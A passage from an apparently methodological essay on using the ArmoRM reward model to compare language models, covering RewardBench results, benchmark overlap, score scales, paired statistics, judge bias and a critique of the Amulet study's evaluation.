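The instruction-following head could do much worse than the gated score, or better on some pairs. Using it alone is the same as giving it a weight of 1 and the other 18 heads a weight of 0. The raw head also lacks the verbosity correction, which could lower its accuracy on LLMBar, where many wrong answers are more elaborate than the right ones.

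However, a low RewardBench total would not necessarily mean that the head measures instruction following poorly. In 490 of the 740 Safety pairs, the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected one complies with a request that a model should decline. A head that measured instruction following perfectly would score the compliant response higher and lose all 490 pairs. Even if it won every other pair, its total would be about 85, which is below ArmoRM's 89.0. A reward model can therefore reach the top of the table only if it sometimes scores refusing a request above complying with it.

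The LLMBar subsets are a much better test of the head than the total. Lambert and colleagues released the pairs and the code, so an evaluator can score all 838 LLMBar responses with the seventh output and count the wins. The head is worth running with and without the verbosity correction, alongside the gated score. If the head wins 60 per cent of the pairs and the gated score wins 76 per cent, the evaluator can't rely on ArmoRM's rank to justify using the head.

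### Overlap with the training data

Reward models can gain an advantage on a benchmark if their training data come from the same sources. Lambert and colleagues point out that UltraRM-13B and PairRM, which did well on RewardBench's prior sets, were trained on the training portions of the same datasets, while others, such as the Starling models, were not.

ArmoRM's gating network had some of this advantage too. Wang and colleagues trained it on 157,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and 93,000 from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. Both datasets also supply pairs for the prior sets. Another 80,000 pairs came from the collection of step-by-step mathematics solutions that RewardBench uses in its Reasoning category.

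ArmoRM's training data shares a source with RewardBench, but there is no direct evidence that ArmoRM trained on any RewardBench pair. Familiarity with the style of the data could still help. It doesn't seem to have helped on the prior sets, where ArmoRM scored 74.3 and FsfairX 74.9. On Reasoning, ArmoRM beat FsfairX by 10.9 points, which accounts for 2.4 points of the 5.4-point gap between their total scores. Some of that gain may come from familiar mathematics and some from the code-related heads, but the category score does not separate the two.

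Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without training on any of it, by trying different data and settings until the score rises. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found some indirect evidence of this in *RewardBench 2*. Scores on the original RewardBench and its successor matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for those the team had trained, which suggests that some outside developers may have tuned their models to the first version.

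### RewardBench 2

The new version, from June 2025, has 1,865 prompts. About 70 per cent are previously unreleased questions from real users of chat assistants. The first version reused prompts from public evaluations, which developers might already have trained on. Malik and colleagues also compared the new prompts with 20 widely used evaluations and found no overlap.

Most items in RewardBench 2 have one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model has to give the correct one the highest score. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on these items, compared with 50 per cent in the first version. Leading models score about 20 points lower than they did there, partly because of the format. For example, a reward model that wins 90 per cent of its comparisons would win all three only 73 per cent of the time if they were independent.

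The total score is the unweighted average of six categories: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus and ties. Two of these categories separately measure skills that Chat Hard largely combined.

Focus follows LLMBar's method. Malik and colleagues had a language model alter the user's prompt slightly and used the answers to the altered prompts as the incorrect responses. For precise instruction following, they added a constraint to each of 160 prompts, such as answering without the letter "u" or ending every sentence with an emoji, and used a script to check which responses obeyed it. All four responses to a prompt came from the same model, so that general quality would reveal as little as possible about which were correct. They also dropped the strictest word-level constraints, because obeying these tended to ruin the answer.

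| Judge | Type | Average | Focus | Precise instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 84.1 | 98.4 | 66.3 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | LLM judge | 82.1 | 96.8 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 79.5 | 80.5 | 61.9 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 76.7 | 95.4 | 37.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 76.5 | 86.2 | 41.9 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Reward model | 73.9 | 97.6 | 45.0 |

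Skywork's reward model had the highest average in the results Malik and colleagues published. QRM-Gemma-2-27B almost always identified responses that answered a different question, which the Focus subset tests, but it picked the response that obeyed a constraint in little more than a third of cases. This is a further reason for caution about ArmoRM's score on Chat Hard, which includes LLMBar, because LLMBar consists largely of pairs like those in Focus.

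The scores for precise instruction following are based on only 160 prompts and have a margin of error of 7 or 8 points, so Skywork's lead over Gemini could be luck. The general models in the table date from 2025, so they are a poor guide to what an LLM judge can do now. ArmoRM is not among the 21 leading judges that Malik and colleagues list, the lowest-scoring of which averaged 72.5.

The ties category is relevant to open-ended prompts, which have many good answers. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above any wrong answer. Malik and colleagues check whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones. A reward model with strong but arbitrary preferences among good answers would add noise to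 any average score, or bias if one of the compared models happened to give the kind of answers it prefers.

Malik and colleagues also found that reward models tend to favour the language model they were built from. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight models and compared how different reward models ranked the answers. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's answers somewhat higher than other reward models did, and the same held for the Qwen and Tulu families. ArmoRM is built on Llama, so an evaluator who uses it to compare a Llama model with a Qwen model should allow for a possible bias towards Llama. The team comparing two versions of one model is less exposed to this problem.

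### Whether accuracy predicts results in use

Benchmark accuracy matters to a developer only if it predicts how well a reward model works in practice. Malik and colleagues tested this first with best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of several responses. They had one language model write 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard evaluations, then had each of 113 reward models pick one. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose.

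The link was weaker for IFEval, the one evaluation of the seven that tests instruction following. IFEval results were also more weakly related to results on the other evaluations, so choosing responses that obey constraints may be a partly separate skill. If so, a high average on a general benchmark is a less reliable guide to that skill.

Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted much less about the results of training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model with reinforcement learning. Very inaccurate reward models gave poor results, but those that scored between about 50 and 69 all led to scores of around 60 on a set of standard tasks. The most accurate reward model scored 72.9, but the language model trained with it scored only 54.5, up from 54.1 before training. Malik and colleagues think this happened because the two models came from different model families.

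Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, went further and had people judge language models trained using reward models. They took nine reward models that ranked well on RewardBench, including ArmoRM, and collected 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they labeled the response it scored highest on each prompt as chosen and a random other response as rejected. They trained a copy of Llama on each of the nine datasets and put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They collected 12,190 votes in six days.

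| Reward model behind the training | Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| ArmoRM | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (the original Llama) | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

ArmoRM came fifth of the nine. Its copy scored 11 points above the original Llama, but the two intervals overlap, so the improvement is uncertain. The 340B model that had scored slightly higher than ArmoRM on RewardBench came last. Across the nine, higher RewardBench scores were associated with slightly worse Arena results.

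That negative relation may not hold more generally, because Frick and colleagues chose only high scorers, and even a useful benchmark can lose its predictive power in such a narrow group. They also tested only one base model and one training method, DPO, which trains a model directly on chosen and rejected responses. The experiment does show that a lead of a few points on RewardBench is a poor reason to prefer one leading reward model to another.

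Frick and colleagues' own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), predicted training results better. It includes about 16,000 votes from the Arena, and accuracy on these votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's score on its weakest categories predicted the results slightly better than its average score did. They suggest that training exploits whatever weakness a reward model has. Category scores matter to an evaluator too, because the evaluation may depend on a category where the reward model is weak.

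Malik and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Xueru Wen's team on whether a reward model's accuracy relates to later performance. They also cite work by Razin's team, who found that training depends on both the accuracy of a reward model and the spread of its scores. They describe RMB, a 2024 benchmark that tests reward models on best-of-N choices but takes its preference labels from an LLM judge, so a high score partly reflects agreement with that judge.

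The training results are only partly relevant to evaluation. The team with the 1,000 creative prompts will not train anything on ArmoRM's scores, so it needn't worry about a mismatch between model families during training. It needs scores that separate responses that follow an instruction from those that don't, and PPE tests this directly.

Frick and colleagues took prompts from IFEval, whose constraints a script can check, and had one language model answer each prompt 32 times. They then paired responses that met the constraints with responses that did not. The model made these errors on its own, whereas researchers deliberately produced the wrong responses in LLMBar's adversarial set. ArmoRM preferred the correct response in 58 per cent of the pairs, as did Claude 3.5 Sonnet when used as an LLM judge. The best reward model did so in 64 per cent, and a naive baseline based on verbosity did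 so in 52 per cent.

ArmoRM scored 93 per cent on LLMBar's natural pairs but did only a little better than chance on the IFEval pairs. An evaluator comparing two versions of one model will mostly see small, unforced differences like those in the IFEval pairs. In IF-RewardBench, dedicated reward models also agreed poorly with people's rankings of several answers to the same instruction. The IFEval and IF-RewardBench results both use the overall score a reward model normally returns, so the accuracy of ArmoRM's instruction-following head on such pairs is still unknown.

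## From response scores to a comparison of models

ArmoRM was weak at judging single IFEval pairs, but a judge that weak can still identify the better of two models if its errors affect both equally. If the errors favour one model, adding prompts only makes the wrong result look more certain.

### The procedure

Suppose the team with the 1,000 creative prompts calls its two versions model A and model B. It can compare them with ArmoRM as follows:

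1. Fix the prompts before generating any responses, and give both models all of them.
2. Decide what text the reward model will see as the prompt, and in particular whether it includes the wish for a creative answer.
3. Choose one output as the main measure: the instruction-following head, that head with the verbosity correction, or the gated score.
4. Generate a response to each prompt from each model, with the same token limit and sampling settings.
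5. Score all 2,000 responses with the same copy of the reward model, the same chat format and the same number precision.
6. On each prompt, subtract model B's score from model A's.
7. Report the average difference and the share of prompts that A wins, each with an interval.

Including a developer's wish in the reward model's input changes what its score predicts. A developer might put "be creative" in a system prompt, or steer the model towards creative writing without putting the wish into words. If ArmoRM's input contains only the request "Describe this teapot for our catalogue" and the response, its instruction-following head predicts how GPT-4 would rate the response as a teapot description, and a plain one could reasonably score higher. If the input also includes the wish, the score can depend on it, though not necessarily strongly. Both models' responses should be scored with the same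 prompt text, even if the models received different prompts. Otherwise two identical responses could get different scores, and ArmoRM's gates would differ too.

A response cut off by the token limit may lose points for reasons unrelated to creativity. Giving both models the same limit doesn't fully solve this, because if model A writes longer answers, it will hit the limit more often. The team should count the unfinished answers from each model and raise the limit if there are many.

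The team should make all these choices before it sees any scores. Three possible outputs, two versions of the prompt text and two ways of summarising the result allow 12 analyses, and an evaluator who runs them all can probably find one that favours the preferred model. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, a study of LLM judges, Han and Kim (2026) froze their judging prompt, sample, hypotheses and analysis code before they requested any of the verdicts they reported. They later dropped one judge and changed a voting rule, and disclosed both changes.

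### What a score difference means

The Bradley-Terry loss ignores a constant added to every score. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of combining several reward models, shows that the constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. If a reward model $r$ fits the training data, then so does

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x),$$

where $C(x)$ is any amount that depends on the prompt but not on the response. When models A and B answer the same prompt, the unknown amount cancels:

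$$r'(x, y_A) - r'(x, y_B) = r(x, y_A) - r(x, y_B)$$

A reward model's bias for or against a type of prompt does not cancel out when language models are tested on different prompts. For example, if a reward model added 3 points to every recipe and took 2 points off every poem, a language model tested on recipes would score 5 points higher than an equally good one tested on poems. The same problem arises when a team compares this year's average with last year's after changing the prompts.

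In practice one network produces all the scores, so $C(x)$ will not be completely arbitrary. But *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar comparisons in the training data. If labelers compared poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, their choices contain no information about whether a good recipe should score higher than a good poem.

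During training, developers can remove the freedom to shift all of a prompt's scores by a constant. *Helping or Herding?* adds a term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. This makes the scores of several reward models comparable, but zero still doesn't mark a fixed level of quality, because the scores of two bad poems will centre on zero just as those of two good ones do.

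The training data fix the absolute level of a regression head's scores, since adding 3 points to every prediction would make the predictions wrong. However, the scores are only predicted ratings. If ArmoRM's instruction-following head averages 0.8 on one set of prompts and 0.7 on another, GPT-4 would probably have rated the first set of responses higher. The responses may be better, the prompts may be easier, or GPT-4 may rate that kind of request more generously.

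Mean rewards could easily differ more between two prompt sets than between two versions of the same model. *Poolwise* (2026) measured differences between prompt subsets for seventeen released scorers on the validation set of HelpSteer2. For one scorer, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, mean rewards differed by 0.21 in standardised units between subsets that differed in length, and by 0.15 between subsets on different topics.

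ArmoRM's gated score is safest to treat like a Bradley-Terry score, because its gates change from prompt to prompt.

### Two scales for the same preference

Even on a shared prompt, a score difference has no universal unit. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining how reward models compute their scores, ran ArmoRM and another reward model of about the same size, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, on about 695 RewardBench pairs. The average gap between the two responses in a pair was:

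| Type of pair | Pairs | Skywork | ArmoRM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 200 | 6.4 | 0.08 | 80 |
| Safety | 200 | 9.4 | 0.10 | 94 |
| Correctness | 200 | 4.5 | 0.02 | 225 |
| Verbosity | 95 | 5.2 | 0.05 | 104 |

Skywork's gaps are about 100 times larger than ArmoRM's, but that does not make its preferences stronger. ArmoRM's training multiplies scores by a factor $\beta$ that starts at 100. At that value, a gap of 0.05 becomes 5, which is close to Skywork's figure. The match is only rough, partly because the table probably describes a plain average of ArmoRM's 19 heads, the default in Nadaf's library, and not the gated score.

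Other reward models differ even more. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024), a study of how well automatic judges rank language models, found that some reward models gave scores between about −0.1 and 0.4, while others gave scores from −3,000 to 5,000.

An evaluator who uses a second reward model as a check therefore can't average the raw differences from the two reward models. If Skywork scores model B higher by 5.2 and ArmoRM scores model A higher by 0.05, the average is almost half of Skywork's figure, and ArmoRM has almost no influence. The evaluator can avoid this by dividing each reward model's differences by their standard deviation, or by reporting a separate win rate for each reward model.

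### Average differences and win rates

Let $d_i$ be model A's score minus model B's on prompt $i$. The average difference over $n$ prompts, with its 95 per cent interval, is

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Comparing prompt by prompt usually gives a much narrower interval than comparing two separate averages, because some prompts get high scores whichever model answers them, and subtraction removes that variation.

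Suppose each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 over 1,000 prompts, the correlation between the two models' scores is 0.8, and A scores 0.01 higher on average. The paired interval runs from 0.004 to 0.016, so A's lead is clear. An evaluator who ignored the pairing would get an interval from −0.003 to 0.023 and could not rule out a tie.

The win rate $w$ is the share of prompts on which $d_i$ is positive, with a tie counting as half a win. Without ties its interval is

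$$w \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}.$$

Han and Kim used a similar rule. They drew a conclusion about two systems only when the win rate was more than 1.96 standard errors from one half.

The win rate and the average difference can favour different models. Suppose A wins seven prompts out of ten by 0.02 each and B wins the other three by 0.10 each. A's win rate is 70 per cent, but the average difference (A minus B) is −0.016, which favours B. The evaluator should read the responses to the three prompts that B won. If A badly misunderstood those prompts, the average reflects a weakness that the win rate hides. The win rate is a better summary if ArmoRM's scores differed on those prompts merely because of odd formatting.

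Uneven margins are common. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored the chosen and rejected responses in five preference datasets with FsfairX, the reward model whose backbone ArmoRM uses. In the three broadest datasets, the margins were widely spread, with a tail of large positive values. Yet in four of the five, FsfairX scored the chosen response higher in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. A dataset can therefore contain a few pairs with very large margins and many in which the rejected response scores higher.

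Another reason to distrust large margins applies specifically to Bradley-Terry models. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, explains, a larger gap makes the preference more reliable, but raters might agree just as firmly about a small but obvious flaw as about a serious one. The gap between two regression scores is easier to interpret because it predicts how many rating points separate the responses.

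If the team samples several responses to each prompt, it should average them within the prompt before calculating the interval. Otherwise it would count 1,000 prompts with five responses each as 5,000 independent tests. The team can also use a bootstrap, in which it draws 1,000 prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the responses to each drawn prompt together, and recalculates the result. It repeats this many times to see how much the result varies.

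### Random error and systematic bias

These intervals account only for random variation in which prompts and responses were sampled. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) points out that the usual practice treats the judge as perfectly accurate and ignores uncertainty about its quality. How much this matters depends on whether the judge's errors are spread evenly across the models being compared.

Take an invented example in which model A really is better on 60 per cent of prompts. One judge picks the better response 75 per cent of the time, whichever model wrote it. The judge awards A three quarters of the prompts A should win and a quarter of those it should lose:

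$$0.60 \times 0.75 + 0.40 \times 0.25 = 0.55$$

Another judge is right 60 per cent of the time when A is better and 90 per cent of the time when B is better, perhaps because it overrates long answers and B writes more. Its overall accuracy is $0.60 \times 0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.90 = 0.72$, almost as high. But A's reported win rate is

$$0.60 \times 0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.10 = 0.40,$$

so the wrong model wins. If the reported rates match these expected values, the intervals are:

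| Prompts | Judge with even errors | Judge with uneven errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45.2–64.8% | 30.4–49.6% |
| 1,000 | 51.9–58.1% | 37.0–43.0% |
| 10,000 | 54.0–56.0% | 39.0–41.0% |

A sample of 1,000 prompts is enough to show that A is better if the reward model's errors affect both models equally, but 100 prompts are not. If the errors favour B enough to give it a false lead, adding prompts makes that lead look more certain.

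Random error also distorts the comparison, because it pulls the win rate towards 50 per cent. The judge with even errors lowers A's win rate from 60 per cent to 55, which halves its lead over 50 per cent, so detecting that lead takes about four times as many prompts. By 1,000 prompts the interval no longer contains the true figure of 60 per cent. The comparison still identifies the better model, but 55 per cent understates the share of prompts on which A is better.

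Better accuracy can even make the comparison worse. Suppose model A should win on 60 per cent of prompts, and a judge picks the right winner 60 per cent of the time, whichever model that is. The judge gives A 52 per cent of the wins and correctly ranks it first. If the judge's accuracy rises to 90 per cent on the prompts that B should win, its overall accuracy rises to 72 per cent, but A's share of the wins falls to 40 per cent and the ranking becomes wrong. Gera and colleagues therefore argue that counting a judge's errors is not enough to predict how well it ranks systems. The evaluator also needs to know how the errors divide between the systems, and measuring this requires some prompts where people have decided the winner.

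*LLMs Judging LLMs* finds that treating both models alike is enough for a judge to identify their ranking when responses fall into two levels, such as pass and fail, but not when there are three or more. In an invented example, model A writes only middling responses, worth 1 point each, so its true average is 1. Model B writes 60 per cent bad responses, worth 0, and 40 per cent excellent ones, worth 2, so its true average is 0.8. If the judge scores bad and excellent responses correctly but gives every middling one 0.6, A averages 0.6 and B still averages 0.8, which puts B wrongly ahead. The judge has no bias towards either model, but it undervalues the kind of response that A writes. Reward scores are open to this problem because they have far more than three levels.

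### How well reward models rank whole systems

Gera and colleagues tested this directly. They had eight reward models, including ArmoRM, and ten general language models score answers from 63 systems to 500 difficult prompts. They prompted each language model in four ways, which made 48 judges in all. They then compared each judge's ranking of the systems with one based on about 300,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena.

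They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. The reward models scored as follows when Gera and colleagues ranked systems by average score and by win rate against the other systems:

| Reward model | Tau, average score | Tau, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.816 |
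| ArmoRM | 0.800 | 0.762 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.786 | 0.780 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.757 | 0.765 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.731 | 0.717 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.728 | 0.716 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 0.716 | 0.712 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.641 | 0.629 |

A tau of 0.80 means that ArmoRM ordered about 90 per cent of the pairs of systems as the voters did. ArmoRM came seventh of the 18 models when each used its best setting. The top model, the 72-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5, reached 0.827, or about 91 per cent. ArmoRM's result is the strongest evidence that it can compare models, and is considerably more encouraging than its accuracy on IFEval pairs.

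The choice between average scores and win rates affected ArmoRM's result more than any other reward model's. Its tau was 0.038 higher with average scores, while the two methods differed by at most 0.014 for the other seven. The size of ArmoRM's margins may therefore carry some useful information, which is a reason to report the average alongside the win rate.

ArmoRM's win rates were also more extreme than people's. Gera and colleagues fitted a curve relating each judge's win rates to those of human voters. On ArmoRM's curve, a human win rate of 60 per cent corresponds to about 64 per cent, and one of 80 per cent to about 89 per cent. Human voters disagree among themselves, which keeps their win rates closer to 50 per cent, and a judge may also respond to surface signs of a strong system. Gera and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. The exaggeration makes differences between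 models easier to detect, but it also makes ArmoRM's win rates unsuitable as estimates of the share of users who would prefer a model.

Systematic bias remained after they corrected for this effect. For each judge, they calculated how far each system's win rate was from the human figure, and then the standard deviation of those errors across systems. ArmoRM's was 0.092, so an error of 9 percentage points for a system was ordinary. Some errors were common to many judges. Most overrated Athene-70B, often ranking it first, and the median judge ranked an older version of GPT-4 38th, while voters ranked it 27th.

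An error that size would matter little when comparing a very strong system with a very weak one, and the 63 systems included many such pairs. But it could easily reverse the order of two versions with true win rates of 55 and 45 per cent. Two versions of one model probably share much of their style, so part of the bias should cancel, but any bias caused by the changes between them will remain.

The study also measured general preference, while the team wants to know about creativity. Gera and colleagues used each reward model's single overall score, so they did not test ArmoRM's instruction-following head. The voters and the automatic judges also judged different responses, because the votes came from a separate set of prompts that the researchers assumed to be similar.

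Han and Kim avoided that last problem by having judges assess 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons on which users had already voted. They tested five LLM judges and no reward models, but their results show how random and systematic errors look in real data. All five judges agreed poorly with individual votes (the median was 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still ranked the nine systems almost as the voters did, with a tau of 0.89, while GPT-6 Luna reached only 0.17.

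They then asked how many verdicts each judge needed to pick the voters' winner reliably, using the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs. Luna failed on 16 pairs even with the largest available samples, of up to 100 verdicts. Its bias may be partly due to its settings, because it ran with reasoning turned off.

Adding a second judge helped only when one of the two was poor. Luna alone reached a conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs and was right on seven. When Han and Kim also required Haiku to agree, the two judges reached a conclusion on only eight pairs but were right on seven of them. Combining Haiku and Flash-Lite didn't help because each made only one mistake, and it was the same one. If the team runs a second reward model alongside ArmoRM, a disagreement would be a reason to look more closely at the responses,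 but agreement may mean only that the models share a bias. ArmoRM and Skywork's 8B model, for example, are both built on Llama.

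## A study that scored stated preferences with ArmoRM

Zhang and colleagues used ArmoRM's instruction-following head to test Amulet, their method for making a model's answers more creative, more concise or otherwise closer to what a user wants. Amulet had the highest average score in 85 of 128 comparisons. The results are decent evidence that the head responds to preferences stated in the prompt. They are weaker evidence that Amulet's answers were better, because GPT-4o, the second judge, sometimes ranked the methods quite differently.

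Amulet needs no training. Before each token, the model calculates two sets of next-token probabilities, one from the question alone and one from the question plus a stated preference, such as "Your answer should be concise as much as possible." Amulet then shifts the output, in many small steps, towards the tokens that the preference made more likely.

Zhang and colleagues, who presented the work at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, used ArmoRM's instruction-following head as their main metric because a targeted preference dataset was hard to find. They also noted that ArmoRM ranked second on RewardBench at the time, but that ranking was based on its gated score, not on this head alone. They do not report comparing the head's scores with human judgements of creativity, conciseness or any other preference they tested.

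### The comparison

The study covered four open models: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. It also covered eight preferences: creative, verbose, concise, uplifting, sycophantic, formal, pleasant and complex. The questions came from four prompt sets:

| Prompt set | Prompts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 1,236 | Single-sentence questions from HelpSteer |
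| Truthful QA | 811 | A part of UltraFeedback |
| UltraChat | 3,845 | Another part of UltraFeedback, filtered |
| Personal | 548 | Personal Preference Eval, an existing test of preference alignment |

The study compared five methods in 128 settings, each a combination of model, prompt set and preference, and the paper reports each method's mean score in each setting. If each method produced one answer per prompt, the study required about 850,000 answers, far too many for human raters to score.

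One row of the results, for Llama-3.1-8B on the Personal set with the preference "creative", looks like this:

| Method | How it produces an answer | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | The model sees only the question | 0.35 |
| Prompting | The model also sees the stated preference | 0.36 |
| Beam search | The program tracks 16 candidate continuations and looks for the most probable answer | 0.36 |
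| Linear Alignment | An earlier method makes a single adjustment towards the preference | 0.46 |
| Amulet | The method adjusts each token choice repeatedly | 0.62 |

Asking the model to be creative raised its mean score by only 0.01, while Amulet raised it by 0.27. Zhang and colleagues describe Amulet's result as a 79 per cent improvement on Base, but a percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the head uses the same spacing as ArmoRM's HelpSteer heads, which is uncertain, Base's 0.35 and Amulet's 0.62 correspond to ratings of about 2.3 and 3.6 out of 5, an improvement of 60 per cent. The difference of about 1.35 rating points is easier to interpret.

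On the same prompts, Llama-2-70B-Chat and the 7B version both scored 0.33 when asked to be creative, but the 7B version scored 0.45 with Amulet. Perhaps Amulet makes a small model more creative than a model ten times its size that is only asked to be. The head may also give higher scores to the style that Amulet's adjustments produce, whether or not people would call it creative.

### Totals without intervals

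Amulet had the highest mean score in 48 of the 64 settings (75 per cent) for creative, verbose, concise and uplifting answers. Linear Alignment led in 13, beam search in two and prompting in one. For the other four preferences, which the paper covers in an appendix, Amulet led in 57.8 per cent of settings and Linear Alignment in 32.8 per cent.

Amulet's win rate varied widely by model and by preference. Of the 64 main settings, it won all 16 with Llama-3.1-8B but only nine of the 16 with Qwen2-7B. It won 15 of the 16 settings for the "creative" preference but only half of those for "verbose".

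The paper reports no confidence intervals, and some wins are tiny. Three of the 48 wins are ties at the two decimal places printed, and in one of these all five methods scored 0.30. Amulet won another seven by a printed margin of 0.01, so the unrounded margin could be anywhere from just above 0 to just under 0.02.

The paper does not give the figures needed to tell whether a lead of 0.01 is more than chance. If each method's scores on the Personal set have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the correlation between the two methods' scores is 0.8, the 95 per cent interval for the difference is 0.01 ± 0.008, which just excludes zero. If the correlation is 0.5, the interval widens to ± 0.013 and the lead could be chance. The lead of 0.16 over Linear Alignment in the row above is very unlikely to be chance.

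The 64 settings also reuse the same prompts and the same judge, so they are not independent tests. If ArmoRM overrates something about Amulet's style, that one bias could decide the result in many settings.

Zhang and colleagues also used ArmoRM to tune Amulet. They chose its learning rate and two other parameters by comparing the head's scores on Truthful QA, with Llama-3.1-8B and the preference "creative". The main results include this combination, and the paper describes no similar search for Linear Alignment. Across the main settings, Amulet won more often with Llama-3.1-8B than with any other model, and more often with "creative" than with any other preference. Tuning may explain part of this lead, but probably not all of it, because Amulet's advantage with that model and preference was equally large on the other two conversational sets, Personal and UltraChat.

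### The preference was part of the scored text

The paper does not specify exactly what text ArmoRM received. The Base scores make it possible to work out part of the answer. Base answers don't depend on the preference, because the model sees only the question. If ArmoRM had also received only the question and the answer, these answers would have scored the same under every preference. For Llama-3.1-8B on the Personal set, they did not:

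| Preference | Mean score of the Base answers |
|---|---|
| Verbose | 0.31 |
| Sycophantic | 0.34 |
| Creative | 0.35 |
| Complex | 0.37 |
| Concise | 0.39 |
| Uplifting | 0.42 |
| Pleasant | 0.48 |
| Formal | 0.50 |

The scored text therefore included the preference. Even if the team generated new Base answers for each preference, random variation could hardly move an average over 548 prompts by 0.19.

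The differences mostly make sense. An ordinary chat assistant is already fairly formal and pleasant, but it rarely flatters the user. The head's scores therefore seem to depend on the stated preference. However, scores for different prompts are not directly comparable, so they do not rank the model's natural traits.

### Overlap with ArmoRM's training prompts

Three of the four prompt sets come from datasets on which Wang and colleagues trained ArmoRM. The overlap matters most for Truthful QA and UltraChat, because their prompts come from UltraFeedback, the main source of the ratings used to train the instruction-following head. Wang and colleagues used more than nine tenths of UltraFeedback's responses, so they probably trained the head on most of these questions.

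This is less serious than training on the test answers. The head was trained on ratings of responses from UltraFeedback's own pool of models, to questions with no added request for creativity or brevity, so it could not have memorised a rating for any of Amulet's responses. It may still score answers to familiar questions more accurately than answers to new ones, or favour the kind of answer that GPT-4 rated highly in UltraFeedback.

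The printed means give little sign that the overlap helped Amulet. Averaged over the four models and the four main preferences, Amulet's gain over Base was:

| Prompt set | Average gain over Base |
|---|---|
| Personal | 0.11 |
| Truthful QA | 0.11 |
| HelpSteer | 0.08 |
| UltraChat | 0.08 |

The Personal set is the only one of the four with no known connection to ArmoRM's training data, and the gain there was as large as on any of the other three.

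*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) also used single ArmoRM heads, scoring models with the HelpSteer helpfulness head and the UltraFeedback honesty head. To avoid a related overlap, it left out six models that had been used to create the HelpSteer and UltraFeedback datasets. One of the six, Llama-2-70B-Chat, appears in Zhang and colleagues' test of larger models.

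### GPT-4o as a second judge

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare Amulet's answers with those of each other method. These comparisons covered the four main preferences and every prompt set except UltraChat. GPT-4o could declare a win, a loss or a tie.

On the Personal set, Amulet won more than 54 per cent of comparisons in every combination of model and preference except Llama-2-7B with the preference for concise answers, where it won 47 per cent and tied 21 per cent. On Truthful QA, its lowest win rate was 52.2 per cent, against Linear Alignment. Zhang and colleagues note on their project page that Amulet had a win rate of at least 62.2 per cent even with Qwen2-7B, where its ArmoRM results were relatively weak.

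Amulet is generally the best of the five methods by both ArmoRM's scores and GPT-4o's verdicts. It did better on "concise" than on "verbose" by ArmoRM's scores, but the order was reversed by GPT-4o's verdicts. The two measures conflict most clearly for Qwen2-7B asked to be verbose on the Personal set. Amulet's mean ArmoRM score there was 0.28, the lowest of the five methods and below Base's 0.31, but GPT-4o's verdicts still favoured Amulet.

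The wording of GPT-4o's instructions may explain some of this. The team asked it which response better matched the preference "without including unnecessary or irrelevant details". This suits a request for conciseness but conflicts with a request to be as verbose as possible. When both answers are verbose, a judge following the instructions closely could choose the less wordy one. The team also asked for the ranking that most people would give, which makes general appeal part of the judgment. The team does not report whether it repeated the comparisons with the answers in the opposite order.

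So GPT-4o's support for Amulet on "verbose" does not show which judge was right. An evaluator would need to read a sample of the Qwen2-7B answers, or at least compare their lengths, but the paper doesn't include the answers or their lengths.

### Too many optimisation steps

Amulet has no direct measure of what the user wants, so it uses a proxy. For each candidate token $a$, it compares the current probability with the probability the model would give without the preference:

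$$u_t(a) = \alpha\big(\log \pi_t(a) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(a)\big)$$

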